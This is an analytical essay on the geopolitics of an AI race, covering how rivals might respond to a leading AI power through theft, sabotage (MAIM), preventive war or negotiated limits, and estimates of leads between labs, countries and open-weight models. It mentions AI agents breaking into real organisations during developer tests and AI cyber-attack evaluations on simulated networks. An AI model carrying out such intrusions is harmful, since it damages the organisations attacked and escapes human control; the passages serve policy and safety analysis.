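| Copying and espionage | Which models and ideas are worth having | Before the copy is out of date | Tighter security |
| A coalition | That the leader threatens every member | Early enough to pool chips and agree on who controls the result | Offer some members a better deal |
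| Trade restrictions | What the leader can't make for itself | Before the leader has stockpiled or replaced it | Stockpile, smuggle or build its own |
| Sabotage | Which projects matter and how advanced they are | Before the lead is decisive | Protect or disperse the projects, or retaliate |
| Preventive attack | That the danger justifies a war | While an attack can still stop the project | Defend itself and threaten to escalate |
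| Negotiated limits | Whether the leader is complying | Before the leader thinks it has nearly won | Accept inspections, refuse or cheat |

Theft can close a gap in AI quickly, since a stolen model works as well for the thief as for its owner. But in the two months a thief might need to get it running, the leader's newest AI would become about 12 percent better if capability doubles every year, and four times as good if it doubles every month. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model. Katzke and Futerman think skilled states may be able to steal a model despite strict security. The leader could cut its computers off from the internet and watch its staff closely, but that would be expensive and might put off the best researchers. Concentrating the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

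Rivals can pool their hardware by forming a coalition. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of the world's AI chips and three rivals have 30, 20 and 10 percent. Together the rivals have 50 percent more chips than the leader, but they have to run a joint project and give every member a copy of the resulting AI. Sharing may be the hardest part, because a member that kept the best model for itself would become the new threat. The leader can also split the coalition by renting its own AI to some members.

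*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. But an embargo doesn't affect chips the leader has already installed, so it would come too late to stop a six-month intelligence explosion that ran on them. It also works only for states that supply something the leader can't quickly replace. The Netherlands has ASML and China refines most of the world's rare earths, but most countries have nothing comparable.

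### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would not wait for a rival to gain a strategic monopoly on power. The rival might also lose control of its AI, which could endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the rival's AI project whether they expect the rival to control its AI or lose control of it. Because each great power could do this to the others, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

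The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Supporters of MAIM want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke each step, and they want inspections so that nobody attacks because of a false alarm.

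Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), object that nobody would know when to act, whereas nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI has a usable red line too, which is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

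The comparison isn't very close, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but a company might automate its research gradually and in private. This kind of red line is useful only if inspectors or spies can tell when someone has crossed it.

Rivals would also need to discover a dangerous project in time to stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasises that this requires a stage of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its author, David Abecassis, fears the final burst of automated research might take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if it would be faster. An earlier line would allow more time, but it would also cover more ordinary AI research, which would make an attack harder for a government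 to justify.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still slow the leader down, by making it spend money on protection or choose research methods that worry its rivals less. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to prevent domination, because a delay may be enough. But if the leader isn't deterred, its rival must either carry out the attack or let the project continue.

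Even successful sabotage might not give a rival a lasting advantage. Destroying computers doesn't erase what the leader's researchers know, and copies of its models may survive elsewhere. Suppose a rival is six months behind and sets the leader back nine months. The rival is now three months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to sabotage the rival's project.

The leader can also make its projects harder to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, partly because modern data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Katzke and Futerman note that monitoring would become harder if developers could train ASI across many sites, or with much less computing power. Sabotage would become harder too. If a leader spread its work over 20 sites and could continue with any five, an attacker would have to disable 16 of them,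 which would be hard to do quietly.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry that deterrence would become dangerously unstable once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, because states could then rely only on the threat of missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability requires each side to be able to see the other's projects and sabotage them. A small country that can do neither gets no protection from MAIM unless a stronger one acts on its behalf.

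Critics also fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair point about motive, but officials may be more willing to order sabotage on weak evidence if it counts as self-defence under their government's doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that small attacks would warn the leading state before anyone launched a large one. They also claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, since the leading state might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

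### Preventive war

States have often fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would fight one over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

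The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AIs were going through an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be more dangerous during an AI race. States have also begun to attack data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But bombing a data centre inside the United States or China would be far more dangerous than bombing a company's buildings in two smaller countries.

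Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly started military conflicts. Players risk nothing when they start an imaginary war, so real governments would probably be more cautious.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman use the danger of war as part of a wider argument against racing. The main reason people give for racing is the belief that ASI would be decisive, and Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow from that belief.

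If ASI would let the United States disarm China, for example, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to build one. China might steal the technology and keep up, in which case the American lead disappears. If good security makes theft impossible, China has more reason to attack. The United States could escape this dilemma in only three ways:

- China doesn't realise how important ASI is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has lost its main reason to race.
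- The United States keeps its progress secret, which would be very difficult for such a large project.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race that it prefers not to risk a war. But the race would then be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

The last possibility suggests that a near-peer might be less likely to attack than a country with no hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that Russia might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' AI projects nor steal their best models.

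If ASI has to improve very rapidly to give a decisive advantage, researchers would have very little time to develop new ways of controlling it, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. A race would leave them even less time. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient ASI would make a coup more likely, so a country that raced to build one to protect its democracy might lose that democracy.

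Their argument is strongest against people who are certain that ASI would be decisive. Someone who thinks it might be decisive has a weaker reason to race, but also less reason to expect war. The argument also depends on governments understanding the stakes and acting rationally. If Rendall and colleagues are right that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as fiction, a country could get much further ahead before anyone tried to stop it.

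### If the belief is false

A rival can act only on what it believes about the leader, so fear of a decisive advantage could cause a war even if no such advantage is possible. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign governments might attack if they thought the United States was about to gain the power to threaten their survival. They distinguish three things such a government might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it wants to use one against that country.

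Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the government's country. Multiplied together, these give a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the government would risk war to avoid any chance above 8 percent, it attacks. Because it acts on its own estimate, it would attack even if its spies and advisers had misjudged what AI could do and the true chance were zero.

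Reassurance might help, by the same calculation. If the United States persuaded the government that the last figure was only 30 percent, the result would fall to 7.5 percent and there would be no attack. Patell and Guest consider public promises, as well as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI should behave. They also discuss stronger measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use its advantage in this way.

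Promises are hard to believe when so much is at stake. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to attack, and by then it might care little about damaging its reputation. A sincere government could lose an election, or change its mind once it had overwhelming power. However, the rival may need reassurance only until it catches up.

Misunderstandings about who controls the AI could add to the danger. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's achievement as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. A company with no military plans could therefore alarm a foreign government.

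Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that would affect the risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work among the most sceptical and Hendrycks's among the least. According to a summary of RAND's research, reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

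Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments, because telling politicians what AI might soon do could help them prepare but could also persuade them that they have to attack. Boasts about future dominance carry the same risk. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

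### Agreeing to stop

Limits on AI development would protect a rival without a war, but the leading country has to want them too. Katzke and Futerman think it should want them, and illustrate why with a game. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, because each country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

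Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. A country that holds back expects 10p points, and one that races expects 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on how good it would be to race alone. If the lone racer got 9 points instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other wouldn't race before holding back itself. If the lone racer got more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other country did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which RAND has also used to study the race. A leader that expects to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a war may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals therefore have the best chance of an agreement while the leader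 is still unsure of winning.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel forced to if Americans keep insisting that there is a race.

Inspectors who can tell whether a country is cheating may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this risk is manageable for ASI, since the largest training projects would look different from most civilian AI and countries could keep them away from military computers. Some contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection argue that traditional arms control doesn't suit AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues expect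 that better algorithms will eventually let developers build ASI with widely available hardware, which would make any limit harder to enforce. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail.

A state that can neither sabotage the leader nor bargain with it can still make itself harder to dominate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, recommends resilience alongside mutual restraint and assurance. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, though their advice is for the United States. A state can make such preparations without knowing exactly how far ahead the leader is, and they are less likely than sabotage to provoke an attack. But they take time, so a state that waited for proof of a decisive lead would probably start too late.

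## How large leads are now

On public tests in autumn 2026, the two leading American AI companies were less than two months apart, and China's best models were about six or seven months behind them. Anyone with enough chips can also run a downloadable model that is roughly four to seven months behind the leaders. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test.

### Between companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for 100 days. Jaeho Lee of Epoch counted the days from each later record-setting model's release to the release of the next. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each.

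A company can lead for much longer than any one of its models, because its next model can overtake its last. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company stayed in first place for more than six months. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts only 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. Lee also counted any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference was within the margin of error. A stricter count would make several of the leads longer.

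The time a model spends in first place doesn't show how far ahead it is. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks of progress. But Anthropic led by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's separate software engineering index.

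By these scores, at least two American companies are within three months of each other, as Kokotajlo hoped, but nobody knows whether they would stay that close during an intelligence explosion.

### Between countries

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better. The lag is the time between those two days. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

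Those data seem to end in late 2025, but newer estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half.

The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months. The American government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and the Chinese developer Zhipu had reportedly delayed new models as a result. American companies were also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. On an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But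 Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, and Chinese models did poorly on some of the new ones.

Other reports suggest that China has almost caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15 percent at the start of the year. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two to three months behind.

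A small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a long lag. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5's score of 158 is about 5 percent higher than GPT-5's score of 150, and OpenAI released the two models more than eight months apart. A 3 percent gap would represent about four months of progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would differ by 16 percent.

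Easy tests also hide differences in ability. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee seller. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the experiment couldn't show which model was best at harder work. But the site cost $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

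China's position also depends on what American companies let others see. Chinese developers can copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, train on American models' answers and read American researchers' blogs. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely.

A controller that wanted to dominate China could therefore gain several months by keeping its best models off the market. The gain would come gradually, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned. Anyone comparing public models would mostly miss it. If American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from for about that long, so the gap between public models might hardly change.

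### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, whereas the best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer. China's lag is therefore much the same as the lag of open-weight models in general. Open weights also limit how far behind a controller's rivals need to fall, as long as somebody keeps publishing new models. A government with no AI company of its own can run the best open-weight model if it has the chips.

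In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Because the index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

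That rule is generous to open-weight models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The stricter figure fits the rest of Epoch's data better, because the average gap in scores was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to beat that score, on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was five months behind when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026 and more than six months behind by 28 May, because the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

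A calculation based only on release dates gives a shorter lag than a daily average. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used release dates and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed model scored 60.

All these estimates of the lag may be too low. Edwards and Emberson warn that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the lag that Epoch estimates at four months would be nearly eight months.

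In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two tests. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which requires 32 steps and might take a human expert 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases.

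| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. But a state trying to disable a rival's infrastructure would need an AI that could carry out a long attack, and the lag was greater on long attacks.

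Later tests suggest the narrowing may have stopped. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. But Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened.

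### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A report in May said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it in three of ten. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI believed such gains were no longer limited to one family of models.

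On this test, Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI lasted about a month. The dates show when AISI tested the models rather than when the companies first had them, so the real interval could have been longer or shorter. The equal results don't prove that the models were equally good, because a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

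Chinese companies have taken much longer. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautioned that the narrowing lag didn't show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours was still predicting that a Chinese model would match Mythos "within months". By this measure, Anthropic led an American competitor by a few weeks and Chinese companies by at least seven months.

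Even with those seven months, an attacker might not have been able to do much against a well-defended state. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and an AI is not penalized for setting off alarms. A lead can also help defenders. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic gave some partners early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find and fix software flaws before the public had a comparable model.

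### Break-ins at real organisations

AI agents also broke into several real organisations in 2026 during tests by their developers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked one of these organisations, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. That model was several months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks.

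These break-ins are weak evidence about a contest between rivals with nearly equal AI. The victims had no reason to expect an attack from an AI under test, and they lacked a state's resources and the power to retaliate. They were more like people without comparable AI than like a rival government with a nearly equal system. Breaking into a company's computers also falls far short of forcing the company, let alone a country, to obey.

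### What the public figures leave out

Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public test results exist for it. In its July 2026 analysis of leading models, Epoch named GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader, but its table listed an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. Epoch notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Most Chinese companies publish their best models, so secrecy probably hides more American progress than Chinese progress.

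Two people using the same model may not have the same capabilities, because access to some functions is restricted. OpenAI lets the public use its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, but this version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has the full cyber functions. Anyone who judged OpenAI's abilities by the public version would underestimate them. A government with full access to Astra would also have a lead over an ally that had only the public version.

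The largest difference between the United States and China may be in chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. According to Epoch's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has been doubling about every nine months. Sixteenfold growth takes four doublings, so at that rate China would need three years to reach the present American level. China could therefore be six months behind in model quality and three years behind in the number of copies it can run.

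That comparison is rough, because Chinese models may need less computing power per copy. Prices suggest that some of them are cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But companies can sell below cost, and the cheapest of these models was also the worst at the attack.

Nobody outside China knows exactly how many chips it has, either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling more than $3 billion worth of chips.

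Counting a country's chips also doesn't show who can use them. By April 2026, five cloud companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A president who wanted to use all of the American share against a rival would first have to persuade or compel those companies to stop serving their customers.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

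An intelligence explosion would quickly make these figures out of date, since a six-month lag could then mean a far larger capability ratio. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

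These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before. The same research would then take 74 percent of the original time, so it would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with tasks they lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

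Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI also measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed code that would take a very large effort. They did so on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. Neither figure shows how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, because the first measures only how much AI the researchers use, and code is only one part of research.

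Epoch's index had shown no large acceleration by September 2026. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. That is about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend of 14. Globaia gives a newer best score of 174, which would be a sharp rise. But its score for GPT-4 is about four points lower than Epoch's score for the original GPT-4, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

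Even an accurate index would show an acceleration late. If a company's AIs began to improve one another rapidly, public scores wouldn't change until the company released one of the resulting models, and a company seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to withhold them.
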